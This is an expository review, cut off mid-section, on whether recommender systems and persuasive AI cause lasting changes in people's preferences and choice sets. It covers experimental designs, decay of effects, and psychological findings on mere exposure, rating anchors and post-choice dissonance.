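# Whether recommender and persuasive systems can cause lasting changes to preferences and choice sets

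## What it means to change someone's preferences or options

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually from records of past behaviour. Such systems choose most of the videos, posts, songs and products that people see on large online services. A persuasive system is one designed, trained or instructed to change attitudes or behaviour, and with AI chatbots it can now do so through open conversation. Economists, psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers have asked whether exposure to these systems changes what people want or the options they choose from, and whether the changes last after the exposure ends.

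Much of the difficulty lies in telling apart changes that look identical from the outside. An invented case helps to separate them.

### One viewer, six possible changes

In January Hanna watches documentaries on a video app most evenings. By June she watches short comedy clips, and documentaries make up about one video in twenty. The company's records show this change but not what led to it, and there are at least six possible explanations.

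The simplest possibility is that only the ranking changed. The app now places comedy clips at the top of the screen, and Hanna plays whatever is near the top. If the company restored January's order, she would go back to watching documentaries immediately.

Or her consideration set shrank. A person's choice set is all the options actually open to her, and her consideration set is the part of it that she notices and weighs. The app may still hold every documentary it held in January, one search away, and none of them comes to mind any more. Marketing researchers developed this idea for shop brands. Shocker, Ben-Akiva and colleagues (1991), in *Consideration Set Influences on Consumer Decision-Making and Choice*, reviewed evidence that most people consider only about three to six brands in a product category. They also described an experiment that changed what people chose by prompting them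 with particular brands, while their evaluations of the brands stayed the same. (That literature often uses "choice set" for the final shortlist, which is much narrower than everything available.)

The choice set itself may have changed. The app may have dropped the documentaries because a licence lapsed. Or film-makers may have stopped making documentaries because their audiences shrank, in which case Hanna would find fewer of them even if she deleted the app.

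A belief change is a change in what someone thinks an option is like. After two disappointing evenings with an app's documentaries, Hanna might conclude that they are now mostly padding. She would then watch fewer of them, though she would still enjoy a good one as much as ever.

Mood can also affect what people choose. *Tasteply* (2026), which describes an experimental interface for steering a feed, separates stable preferences from situational ones that turn on and off with context. It may be that Hanna always liked comedy when tired and only her job changed in spring.

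When people say an app changed what someone wants, they usually mean a taste change, which is a change in how much a person values an option whose features she already knows. Hanna remembers exactly what a good documentary offers, could watch one now, and is well rested, but she cares for it less than she did in January. Her preference has clearly reversed only in this case, if a preference is a ranking of one option over another that guides choice when both are available and understood.

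One case is hard to classify as a change in either belief or taste. Suppose Hanna had never seen short comedy before February and found that she loved it. Her taste may have changed, or she may have discovered what it already was. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who is unsure of her own preferences and learns them from how much she enjoys the goods a provider chooses to offer her. It seems best to count such learning as a change in her beliefs about herself, though it can still be important and lasting. In the model, when the provider's offerings vary too little, each new experience repeats what the consumer already knew, she learns about the alternatives more slowly, and her mistaken demand can sustain itself.

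### What people do and what they say

A revealed preference is inferred from behaviour such as clicks or purchases, while a stated preference is what a person reports when asked. Hanna's clicks reveal a preference for comedy, but she may say she would like to watch more documentaries. Neither kind of evidence is automatically reliable, because she may be flattering herself and her clicks may depend more on the screen layout than on what she wants.

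Let *A* be the available options, *E*(*A*) the ones a person considers, and *u*(*x*) the value she places on option *x*. She then chooses the *x* in *E*(*A*) with the highest *u*(*x*). Dean (2022) points out in *Bounded Rationality I*, a set of economics lectures, that in this bare form the model has no testable implications. It fits any record of choices if we assume that the person values every option equally and considered only the one she picked. Every click Hanna made is therefore consistent both with her taste having reversed and with documentaries no longer crossing her mind. Experiments designed to detect lasting change try to separate these two explanations, which takes further assumptions or richer data.

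Recommenders rely mostly on behaviour and on ratings of things people have already tried. According to *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), they ask direct questions mainly of new members, who rate a few chosen items when they join. The paper examines a prompt on the film site MovieLens that asks members to predict their reaction to a film they have not seen, and finds that people predict their own ratings better than recommender systems do. Asking people therefore provides information that their behaviour does not. But their answers can also be inconsistent, as earlier work cited in the paper found that the same user rated the same item differently on different occasions.

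### How a recommender works, and how a persuasive system differs

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), written partly by people who work on large commercial systems, describes a simplified design that many of these systems share. The system starts with a pool of items that can contain billions, excluding any that moderators have removed. A fast, rough process called candidate selection narrows the pool to a few hundred or a few thousand items that might suit the user at that moment. A ranking model then scores each candidate, typically based on a prediction of how the user will respond. The system shows the highest-scoring items, often after adjusting the list as a whole, for instance to avoid ten videos on one subject.

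The predicted responses are forms of engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, watch time, replies or return visits. Operators choose these signals because they expect them to track value to the user, the company or someone else, and the match is never complete. In the code that X (2026) published for its "For You" feed, a model estimates the probability of fifteen separate actions, among them liking, replying, sharing, muting and reporting. The system then adds them up:

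score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. In an example with invented numbers, a view counts 1, a share 4 and a block −20. A comedy clip with a 0.6 probability of a view, 0.05 of a share and 0.01 of a block scores 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.60. A documentary with probabilities of 0.3, 0.05 and 0.001 scores 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.48, so the clip ranks first. The sum has no term for what Hanna would say she wants, or for what she will want next year.

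Hanna's response then affects her recommendations in two ways. It joins her history, which is an input to the ranking model, so her next feed can change immediately. It also becomes training data. *DRanker* (2026), which describes the model that orders the Disney+ homepage, reports that engineers retrain the model frequently during the week on several months of engagement records, or hundreds of millions of examples. If Hanna played a clip because it was at the top, the data still record it as a clip she played, so engineers need a further correction for the model to separate how much she liked the clip from the effect of its position.

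*Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes a test on Yandex Music in which one model replaced more than fifteen candidate generators and two ranking stages. The model still generates candidates and ranks them, but it no longer uses a separate component for each step.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) models how a user's preferences change as she uses a recommender. At time *t* the user has preferences *u*ₜ, a list of numbers representing how much she values each feature of an item. The system shows her a slate of items, *s*ₜ, and she picks one, *x*ₜ. The value she gets from it is *u*ₜ · *x*ₜ, the sum of the item's features, each multiplied by how much she values it. Her internal state then changes, partly because of the slate. The slate is therefore one of the causes of her next preferences, *u*ₜ₊₁, whereas most discussions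 of recommendation treat it only as a menu. Whether real slates change preferences by a noticeable amount is an empirical question that the notation doesn't settle.

A persuasive system typically has a target, such as a vote, a purchase, a belief about vaccines or another month's subscription. It composes the message itself, whereas a recommender ordinarily selects from things other people made. In conversation, a persuasive system can also answer an objection the person has just raised. It acts most directly on beliefs and attitudes, while a recommender acts first on the ranking of options, which then affects what people consider. The categories overlap, since a shopping chatbot that suggests three kettles and argues for one of them both recommends and persuades. A companion chatbot may also change its user's attitudes through months of company without presenting an argument.

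### What "lasting" could mean

In the weakest sense, a change is lasting if it is still there some days later, while the influence continues as before. Hanna's new habits easily meet this standard, and so would a mere reordering of the screen, which lasts as long as the company keeps it.

A more demanding question is how much of the effect remains after the influence stops. To measure this persistence, researchers can leave a washout period, a time without the influence, before the final measurement. If Hanna's phone breaks in June and she spends July watching a friend's DVDs, her choices among them are better evidence about her tastes than another month of clicks.

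A change might also resist attempts to reverse it. For example, Hanna might still end up watching comedy after the company spends August promoting documentaries, or after she resolves to go back to them. But a lasting change may also be easy to reverse. A false belief about a product can last for years after the advertisement and disappear within a minute when somebody corrects it.

All of these need a baseline, which is how Hanna's preferences would have developed without the system or under some reference system, since people's preferences drift on their own. Carroll and colleagues propose one approximation, the preferences a user would develop with a recommender that picks at random. Changes to the choice set can last without changing the person at all. If the documentary studio closes, Hanna's options stay narrower even if she loves documentaries as much as before.

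### Do tastes change at all?

Economists long treated tastes as given. Stigler and Becker (1977) built a research programme on this practice in their influential paper *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, which proposed that analysts treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain differences in behaviour by prices and incomes, broadly understood.

Stigler and Becker's leading example is a person who likes good music more the more she hears. They argue that her underlying desires stay the same. She wants "music appreciation", which she produces from her time and her accumulated skill as a listener. Listening adds to that skill, so the same amount of appreciation takes less time to produce, and she consumes more of it. In their account of harmful addiction, past use has the opposite effect. Heroin depletes the user's capacity for euphoria, so each unit of euphoria takes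 more of the drug. If her demand for euphoria falls only slightly as it becomes harder to produce, she uses more heroin even as her euphoria declines.

Stigler and Becker treat advertising similarly. Each unit of a product gives a buyer *g* units of something she wants, such as prestige, so the effective price of prestige is the product's price divided by *g*. Advertising raises her estimate of *g*, "correctly or incorrectly". If her estimate doubles, prestige seems half as expensive and she buys more. They offered this account in opposition to the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who held that the central function of advertising is to create desires. In the vocabulary above, they reclassify a supposed taste change as a belief change.

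Stigler and Becker presented stable tastes as an assumption to judge by its results, not as something they had proved. They argued that explaining behavior by saying "her tastes changed" tends to end an inquiry just when it gets interesting. That complaint is fair, but listening skill and euphoric capacity are hard to observe, and an analyst who can always posit another hidden stock like these will seldom have to admit that a taste changed.

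Work on endogenous preferences holds that institutions, advertising and habit help form what people want. In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles (1998) defines preferences as the attributes of a person, including values, habits and addictions, that along with beliefs and capacities explain what that person does. He argues that people mostly acquire preferences as they acquire an accent, often without intending to, and that markets and workplaces shape them through the tasks people do, the company they keep and the norms that benefit them there. In one experiment he cites, Paul Breer and Edwin Locke (1965) gave people sets of tasks for less than four hours and then found changes in attitudes, from views on how best to organise a work group to abstract values about the individual and society. Bowles acknowledges that few of the effects he lists have evidence that would convince a confirmed sceptic.

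His most useful contribution here is a test for whether a preference has changed. New incentives can change behaviour while preferences stay the same, so a changed preference must also explain what the person does in situations unlike the one that produced it. For Hanna, that situation is choosing from the DVD shelf.

The two views disagree less about Hanna than it might seem. After five months she knows the comedians and understands the running jokes, so she gets more out of a clip than she would have in January. Stigler and Becker would call this accumulated skill, and Bowles could call it an acquired preference. Either way, she now places a higher value on something whose features she knows, which is a taste change in the sense defined earlier, and the change could outlast the app. Lasting effects are therefore possible even if tastes are stable in Stigler and Becker's sense. The views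 differ more over remedies. Accurate information should undo the effect if the app gave Hanna a false picture of what documentaries are like, but if it changed what she cares about, she could know all the facts and still choose the clips.

### Terms for judging a change

Whether such a change is bad is a separate question, and arguments about it often use three terms. The first is manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's own reasoning. Philosophers dispute the exact definition, including whether manipulation must be intentional.

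A person is autonomous when they govern their life by their own motives and have adequate options to choose from. Theories of autonomy differ over what makes a motive a person's own, given that earlier influences shape every motive.

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. Some accounts measure it by how she feels or by whether she gets what she wants, and others by goods such as health and friendship that may benefit her even if she doesn't want them.

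## How researchers detect a lasting change in preferences

Viewing records alone can't show whether Hanna's tastes changed, so researchers who study lasting change have had to design experiments.

### Why usage logs are not enough

A second invented viewer, Omar, has the same record as Hanna. Suppose Hanna came to value comedy more because she saw so much of it. Omar had loved comedy for years, but he joined the app to watch one documentary, and its predictions took five months to reflect his taste. Hanna's case is influence, in which content changes the person, while Omar's is selection, in which an existing taste determines the content. Because their records match, researchers can't use them to determine which process occurred.

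Most users' choices probably reflect a mixture of old and recently acquired preferences. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) draws on a theory from media research called reinforcing spirals, in which people's interests guide what they choose, and what they see then changes the interests behind their next choice. Someone who picks comedy every night for a year may therefore be expressing an old preference, a recently acquired one, or both.

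A recommender's accurate predictions are poor evidence that it did not change people's tastes, because it may have helped produce the tastes it predicts. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) models a system that assumes tastes are fixed, while its recommendations shift those tastes towards whatever it recommends. Under certain conditions, the system still ends up with a correct estimate of what its users like.

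Researchers can also easily see a change in taste where there is none. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, simulated users who picked at random from a list of 30 recommended items and so had no tastes that could change. With some algorithms, repeated retraining still made the recommendations less diverse and more concentrated on popular items. An analyst who saw only the log of their choices could easily conclude that these users had come to prefer popular items.

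Statistical controls don't reliably recover long-term effects from non-experimental data. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) collected what specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities know about long-run effects. They describe a 21-month randomised experiment on the music service Pandora that varied how much advertising listeners heard. When analysts tried to recover the long-term effects with non-experimental methods, their estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Methods that estimate preference shifts from logs, such as the one Carroll and colleagues propose, also need assumptions about how preferences change, which researchers can't fully check using the logs.

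*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) partly separates the effect of recommendations from users' own preferences. Browsing records omit what YouTube recommended, while audits with automated accounts omit what a real person would have watched anyway. The researchers therefore had four bots watch the same 60 videos from a real user's history. One bot then continued with the videos the person actually watched next, and the other three followed recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that followed the user's history, and the gap was widest for heavy viewers of far-right content.

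The bot experiment is good evidence that YouTube's algorithm in 2021–22 was not pulling those viewers toward more extreme videos. But the design treats whatever a person watched next as that person's own preference, and the person formed that preference partly on YouTube, possibly with help from earlier recommendations. The experiment can therefore separate the algorithm's effect at the time from viewers' existing preferences, but it cannot show how those preferences formed.

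### Building a fairer test

Suppose researchers run an experiment on Hanna's app. They randomly assign 1,000 users to a comedy-heavy feed for eight weeks and another 1,000 to the ordinary feed. Random assignment makes the groups' earlier tastes alike on average, so selection can't explain a later difference larger than chance would produce. The ordinary-feed group also serves as a baseline, because both groups age, change jobs and hear about new shows at the same rate on average.

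*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates the effects of Netflix's recommendations from haphazard variation in what the service showed people. It then checks the estimates against an experiment in which Netflix randomly boosted some categories of titles for five weeks. Each of the experiment's eight arms had about a million users.

Randomly assigning people to a comedy feed would show only that the feed changed what they watched, which it could do simply by putting comedy at the top. So at the end of the experiment, all participants leave their feeds and choose from the same test menu, such as twelve programmes in the same order. Differences in ranking or availability then can't explain differences in their choices. If participants must also open every description before choosing, the differences are also unlikely to arise because some people considered fewer programmes.

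Beliefs are harder to equalise. The researchers can give everyone the running time, a fair synopsis and a trailer, so that differences in choices are less likely to come from mistaken ideas about the documentaries. But a trailer can't convey what it is like to have followed a comedian for two months, so the researchers can't fully separate what the comedy group has learned about its own enjoyment from its taste.

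Participants should also get what they choose. If the researchers draw one of Hanna's choices at random and she spends the next half hour watching it, she has a reason not to pick the worthy documentary just to look good. To measure how much someone would pay, economists often use the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. A participant names the most she would pay, the experimenter draws a price at random, and she buys at the drawn price if it is no higher than her figure. Her figure affects whether she buys but not what she pays, so she does best by naming her true maximum.

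*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a hypothetical version of this mechanism when 530 people compared four AI chat models, so participants lost no money if they named a careless figure. Ratings and stated willingness to pay gave the same favourite model 72% of the time. Explicit judgements and behaviour, such as which model a person wrote to first, agreed in only about 30–39% of cases, compared with roughly 25% expected by chance. A study that finds a change on one of these measures may well have found none on another.

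### After the influence stops

So far the experiment measures tastes on the day the comedy feed ends, so some of the difference could be a passing mood or the novelty of a show that everyone in the group has just discovered. A washout period gives these time to fade before researchers measure tastes again. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft experiment that changed only the first screen people saw after an app updated, with about 300,000 users in each group. Views of the app's regular page fell significantly in the first week, but by the end of the third week the difference was no longer statistically significant. If the test had ended after one week, this brief disruption would have looked like a change in habits.

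Technology companies rarely test whether an effect persists after they undo the change that caused it. Their experiments typically last between three days and three months, according to Sigerson and colleagues, and the companies use "long-run effect" to mean the effect of a change that stays in place. Even a year-long test can't show what would remain after the change was undone if the test never undoes it. The treatment also changes somewhat during the test, because the algorithm keeps learning from new data.

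These experiments still help show how effects develop. Specialists at the platforms think that an effect seldom changes direction between the short and the long run, and in 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision at two weeks would have matched the one at two months 95% of the time. The size of an effect is less stable; at Pinterest, a notification badge raised daily use by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. Effects do sometimes reverse. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above the comparison group's.

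Researchers can also turn a recommender on and then off for the same people. Comparing each person with herself removes fixed differences between people, and a group that never gets the recommender shows how much preferences drifted anyway. If someone given a comedy feed returns to her old choices when it ends, she was only responding to the feed while it was on. If her choices stay changed, some effect has carried over. Designers of drug trials try to eliminate carry-over, but here researchers want to measure it. An experiment on the social network X came close to this design by moving some users onto the algorithmic feed and others off it.

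### How one follow-up can mislead

Suppose the comedy group picks comedy 10 percentage points more often than the control group on the last day of the treatment, and 4 points more often 30 days later. Whether 40% of the effect is lasting depends on whether the gap stays at 4 points or keeps shrinking.

If the effect decays exponentially, it loses the same proportion in every equal stretch of time. It kept 0.4 of its size over 30 days, so after *t* days it is

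E(*t*) = 10 × 0.4^(*t*/30)

A 10-point gap that shrinks to 40% of its size every 30 days has a half-life of about 23 days (30 × ln 2 / ln 2.5). By day 90, only about 0.6 points remain (10 × 0.4³).

But suppose 4 points are permanent and the other 6 halve every three days. Then

E(*t*) = 4 + 6 × 0.5^(*t*/3)

This curve also starts at 10, rounds to 4.0 on day 30, and is still at 4 on day 90. An intermediate case, with a permanent 2 points plus 8 that halve every 15 days, also gives exactly 4 on day 30 but leaves about 2.1 on day 90. The measurements at the start and on day 30 fit any permanent part between zero and about 4 points, so one follow-up can't distinguish these cases.

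A second follow-up at day 90 would help show whether the change lasts, if the study is large enough. With 1,000 people in each group, each making one choice, the 95% confidence interval around the gap between groups is about 4.4 points either way, which is too wide to distinguish a gap of 0.6 points from one of 4. With 10,000 in each group, it shrinks to about 1.4 points either way. Even if the gap stayed the same from day 30 to day 90, that wouldn't prove the change was permanent, because an effect with a half-life of five years would barely shrink in two months.

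A field experiment with many follow-ups shows how unevenly effects can fade. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a large Chinese short-video platform that recruited celebrities to record clips urging viewers to go to bed. For about a week in 2022, the platform boosted the clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, and stopped boosting them for any user whose feed had already included one. Late-night use was 13.8% higher in the treatment group during the campaign week, then between 3.6% and 6.9% higher over the next eight weeks, ending at 3.6%. The effect on total use started at about 2.1%, stayed at 0.8–1.0% for six weeks and then became indistinguishable from zero.

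The late-night effect at least halved in the first week after the campaign. If it had kept halving every week, it would have been around 0.05% by week eight, so a single exponential curve starting in the campaign week fits the data badly. The poor fit doesn't show that part of the effect is permanent, because a curve starting that week combines the direct effect of the boosted clips with the later decay of their after-effects. Starting the curve at week one would be better, and a slow fade towards zero from there is quite possible.

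### Four places where a change can be kept

An effect that outlasts its cause may be stored in the person or somewhere else, so the viewers in Luo and colleagues' experiment may not have changed at all.

| Where the change is kept | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Hanna values comedy more, or has formed a habit | Let her choose somewhere else, as from a friend's DVD shelf |
| The account | She still follows twenty comedians | Remove the follows and subscriptions, or give her a new account |
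| The algorithm's model of her | Her old clicks still shape its predictions | Reset her history, or give the same history to a bot |
| The surroundings | Her friends now watch comedy, or a documentary studio has closed | Randomise whole towns or friendship groups, and track what producers make |

Bots are useful here because they have no preferences. In a second experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave bots a history of far-right videos and then switched them to moderate news. Far-right recommendations nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the earlier history was 30 or 120 videos long. They lasted longer on the homepage, particularly after a longer history. A person who made the same switch could therefore keep getting recommendations based on her old viewing for some time, even if she no longer had the old preference. If a study ends its treatment but lets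 people keep their accounts, the effects it finds during the washout period may come from these homepage recommendations rather than from a lasting change in preferences.

Luo and colleagues argue that the effect they found was stored mainly in the algorithm. After the campaign, the platform recommended more from categories popular with people who like celebrity content, with larger increases in the categories most closely connected to it. Viewers also became more likely to play what the app recommended, but this increase was spread over almost all categories. If the clips had worked like advertisements for celebrities, it should have been larger in the categories more closely connected to celebrity content. Use of live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, hardly changed.

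The pattern fits an algorithm that learned something new about its users, though the researchers concede that they can't fully exclude a stronger general attachment to the app. A more direct test would be to reset the profiles of a random half of the treated users and check whether their extra late-night viewing disappeared. Both groups also share an algorithm that learns from everyone's behaviour, so some of what it learned from treated users probably reached the control group, which would make the measured effect too small.

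Changes in the options available to everyone are the easiest to miss in an experiment that randomises individuals. If feeds that recommend comedy put a documentary studio out of business, the treatment and control groups both lose its films, so comparing them will show no effect, however large the loss.

### Dropouts, guesses and null results

People don't drop out of long studies at random. Suppose the documentary lovers who got the comedy feed dislike it and delete the app. The users who remain in that group will like comedy more than the control group does, so the experiment will appear to show a change in taste even if nobody's taste changed. Researchers can reduce this bias by following up with everyone they assigned, including those who quit, and by calculating how much the result could change if the missing people differed from the rest.

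In *More of the Same?* (2025), Kasangu, Starke and Trattner recruited 200 people for a news recommender experiment, and 34 dropped out within 48 hours. They left before the two groups received different feeds, so those feeds can't have been the reason. In a study lasting several months, people could also drop out because of the feeds.

Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find. Someone who has just spent eight weeks with a comedy feed and now gets a questionnaire about comedy can work out the hypothesis and give answers that support it. Researchers can reduce this risk by hiding the key questions among others, or by having a different organisation send the follow-up months later. In experiments that platforms run on their ordinary users, people generally don't know they are taking part, which removes the problem. But nobody has asked for their consent, and the researchers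 usually learn only what people did.

A study that finds no significant change in preferences may have missed one. Kasangu and colleagues found no significant change in their participants' topic preferences, but with 166 people and a gap of two days, they could have missed a fairly large effect. Participants also completed the second survey of topic preferences before seeing the personalised feed, so the comparison couldn't have detected any effect of that feed.

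To show that an effect is small, researchers need a study precise enough to rule out larger ones. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of YouTube and let people choose what to watch. They varied whether two or three of every four recommendations took the same political side as the last video. Showing three changed what people watched. Among conservatives, for example, the share of liberal videos fell by 12 percentage points, but opinions on gun control and the minimum wage barely changed.

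The three studies with this design could reliably detect shifts of between 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one found two small significant shifts, of 0.03 and 0.05. For conservatives in the gun-control study, the confidence interval ended at 0.04, equivalent to 16% of them moving one step on each five-point question. Limits like this make the null results much more informative than a bare "not significant". They support a definite conclusion about effects measured straight after an average of 23 minutes' viewing but, as Liu and colleagues emphasise, can't exclude effects from months of exposure.

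### What people report after 22 months

PRISM-X has one of the longer gaps between measurements. In 2023, 1,500 people wrote a short description of how they wanted an AI system to behave. About 22 months later, 530 of them were shown their old text, and 488 (92%) agreed or strongly agreed that it still represented their preferences. Meanwhile, the share of the 530 who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. At first sight, much more exposure to AI had not changed how people wanted it to behave.

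The same people could then edit their text, and 248 did. Most edits were short. Some only tidied the wording, but others softened or dropped a rule. When Kirk and colleagues grouped the wishes into 20 themes, only the desire for personalised guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of participants.

The study had participants edit their own text from 2023, so nobody had to remember what they wanted then. But this also made it easy to agree with the old text. Most people like to appear consistent, and anyone who didn't bother to make changes counted as stable. A general wish for honest and polite answers can also stay the same through many changes in what a person enjoys. The study had no comparison group whose use of AI had stayed low, so it can't show what effect, if any, the extra use had.

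The 92% figure for stable wishes covers only the people who returned, and 970 did not. The share in the original sample could range from 33%, if all 970 changed their minds, to 97%, if none did, though neither extreme is likely.

A person's tastes can change while their stated wishes stay the same. Someone could write every January that they want an app to show them serious documentaries, and mean it each time, but enjoy them a little less every year. To detect the change, researchers would have to offer the person the same selection of programs each year and record what they choose.

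## How exposure, ratings and past choices shape what people want

A feed repeatedly shows Hanna some kinds of video, may display a number predicting how much she will like one, and has her choose dozens of times an evening. Psychologists were studying these influences long before feeds existed, and experiments have found that each can change what people say they like. It is much less clear how long the changes last.

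### Mere exposure

Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that repeatedly encountering something is enough to make people like it more, even without a reward. In his first experiment, 72 people read aloud made-up "Turkish" words from cards that they saw for about two seconds each. Each word appeared between 0 and 25 times, and Zajonc rotated the words so that each was common for some participants and rare for others. He then told participants that the words were adjectives and asked them to guess how good or bad each word's meaning was. All twelve words got better ratings, on average, when people had seen them often. In a second experiment, participants only looked at Chinese-like characters, so ease of pronunciation couldn't explain the result, and the effect appeared for eleven of the twelve characters.

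A guess about what a word means is strictly a belief, not a preference. In his third experiment, Zajonc came closer to measuring preference by showing participants yearbook photographs and asking how much they might like the man in each. Nine of the twelve faces received higher ratings when shown more often.

Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of showings, so going from one showing to two raised them about as much as going from ten to twenty. Zajonc used this to explain why other researchers had found no effect with ordinary English words. If someone has already seen a word a thousand times, ten more showings add almost nothing to how much they like it. By the same reasoning, a feed should affect Hanna's liking for a comedian she has never heard of far more than her liking for documentaries, which she has watched for years.

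The effect can also apply to products. In an experiment that Zajonc describes, women saw nonsense syllables on slides and then chose between boxes of nylon stockings branded with those syllables. They tended to take the brand they had seen more often. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) cites a study that used pictures of invented products. Each extra showing raised the rated attractiveness of a product's proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

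Across 81 articles, liking for visual material typically rises with repeated showings and then falls, forming an inverted U, but liking for sounds doesn't follow the same pattern. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes a two-factor explanation, in which viewers first learn that the thing is harmless, which feels good, and later get bored with it. Boredom may come sooner with simple things because there is less to learn from them, so no single number of repetitions marks the turning point.

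A more basic objection is that people may come to like repeated items mostly because those items stand out from the others around them, as Mrkva and Van Boven (2020) argue in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*. They compared earlier experiments in which people saw a Chinese character nine times. On a scale from −3 to 3, its average rating was 0.77 when other characters in the slideshow appeared three times, but −0.02 when others appeared 243 times. Because those figures come from different experiments, Mrkva and Van Boven also varied relative and absolute exposure separately in one of their own. Relative exposure increased liking, and absolute exposure had no significant effect. If they are right, fifty comedy clips will increase a viewer's liking for comedy more in a feed with five documentaries than in one with five hundred.

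Some studies have failed to find the effect. *Study challenges idea that we prefer faces we've seen more often* (Young, 2022) describes four experiments by Jason Chow and colleagues, each with about 50 younger and 50 older adults. Participants saw faces a varying number of times and rated them five to ten minutes later. Repetition made no difference to liking in any of the experiments. Chow and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to say they dislike someone because of their face, which wouldn't apply to songs or pictures.

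Where the effect appears, it has limits. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, found that repetition made neutral and mildly pleasant smells more pleasant but left unpleasant and very pleasant ones unchanged. *When twice is better than once* reports that liking increased when other items came between the repetitions, but not when the same item appeared twice in a row. An ordinary feed meets both conditions quite well because it mixes many mildly interesting things.

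Zajonc left open whether the effects of exposure were stable. One of the longest delays he reports is in a 1937 study by Abraham Maslow, who showed people 15 paintings on four successive days. Six days after the last showing, they liked those paintings more than 15 unfamiliar ones by the same artists. Zajonc thought poorly of the early studies as a group, because the experimenter was often the class instructor, who sometimes expressed his own preferences beforehand, and students could hear each other's answers. Mere exposure is a plausible way for a feed to create a mild liking for something new, but these experiments are weak evidence of a lasting change in taste.

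### Predicted ratings as anchors

Many services have shown users a predicted rating for an item and later asked for their own. People's judgements tend to stay close to a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Most research on anchoring used questions with correct answers, such as the number of African countries in the United Nations. In the 2011 workshop paper *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested whether anchoring also applies to enjoyment.

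In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Before it started, the researchers told some of them that a recommender had predicted they would give it 1.5 stars out of five, and told others that it had predicted 4.5. Both predictions were made up. The first group gave the episode 2.78 stars on average and the second gave it 3.48, while people who saw no prediction gave it 3.22.

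The gap was about as large (2.88 against 3.43) when people saw the prediction only after the episode. The prediction couldn't have changed how funny they found the episode while watching, so Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the anchor probably affects people as they decide on a rating. When the recommender was described as an early test version, the averages were 2.83 and 3.08, which did not differ significantly. People seem to have treated the prediction partly as evidence, and given it less weight when they had reason to doubt it.

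The second experiment used a real recommender and raised or lowered its predictions by 1.5 stars. People who saw raised predictions rated their programme about half a star higher, relative to the system's true prediction, than people who saw lowered ones. In the third, 61 people rated jokes alongside predictions that researchers had raised or lowered by up to 1.5 stars. Each one-star change in a prediction moved their ratings by an average of 0.35 stars. The journal version of this work, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), also reports a linear effect, so even small prediction errors distort ratings in proportion to their size.

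The anchor may have changed how people used the star scale without changing their enjoyment. Later experiments by the same group measured willingness to pay instead. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018), altered recommendations changed how much participants would pay for digital songs, even when they had to listen to the song immediately before naming a price. Each additional star raised the price by 10–15%, according to the University of Minnesota's Carlson School of Management. This effect is harder to explain by how people use the star scale. But these experiments measured immediate judgements, and a price named with the recommendation still in mind is weak evidence of what the person would pay a month later.

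The record of a biased rating may last longer than the bias itself. Suppose a system overestimates Hanna's liking for a show by one star. At the average rate in the joke experiment, she rates it 0.35 stars too high, and the system stores her rating as evidence about her taste. If the system then predicted her next rating of the show from that one alone, its error would shrink to 0.35 stars, then to about 0.12, and continue toward zero. But a recommender also uses her rating to make predictions about other shows and other people, and it keeps making new errors.

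*Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance* simulates this loop and finds that, over time, the system's predictions became less accurate and what users consumed became less diverse and less relevant to them. Large biases did disproportionately more damage, and past ratings alone would probably not be enough to remove the bias. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) also reports that correcting ratings afterwards is very problematic, probably because anchors affect different people and items so differently. It recommends preventing the bias when users give their ratings. An anchor may have a lasting effect on the algorithm's model of Hanna, even if her own tastes recover by the next morning.

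### Does choosing something make people like it more?

In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), Jack Brehm asked women to rate eight household products, let each choose one of two products as a gift, and then asked for the ratings again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen product and fall for the rejected one, especially when the two had first been rated about equally. Brehm explained this with Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find it uncomfortable when their thoughts and actions conflict, and try to reduce the conflict. For example, someone who has given up a good lamp can reduce the conflict by deciding that the lamp was ugly. If this is right, each of Hanna's clicks may strengthen the preference it appears to reveal.

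Researchers usually measure the effect as a "spread":

spread = rise in the chosen item's rating + fall in the rejected item's rating

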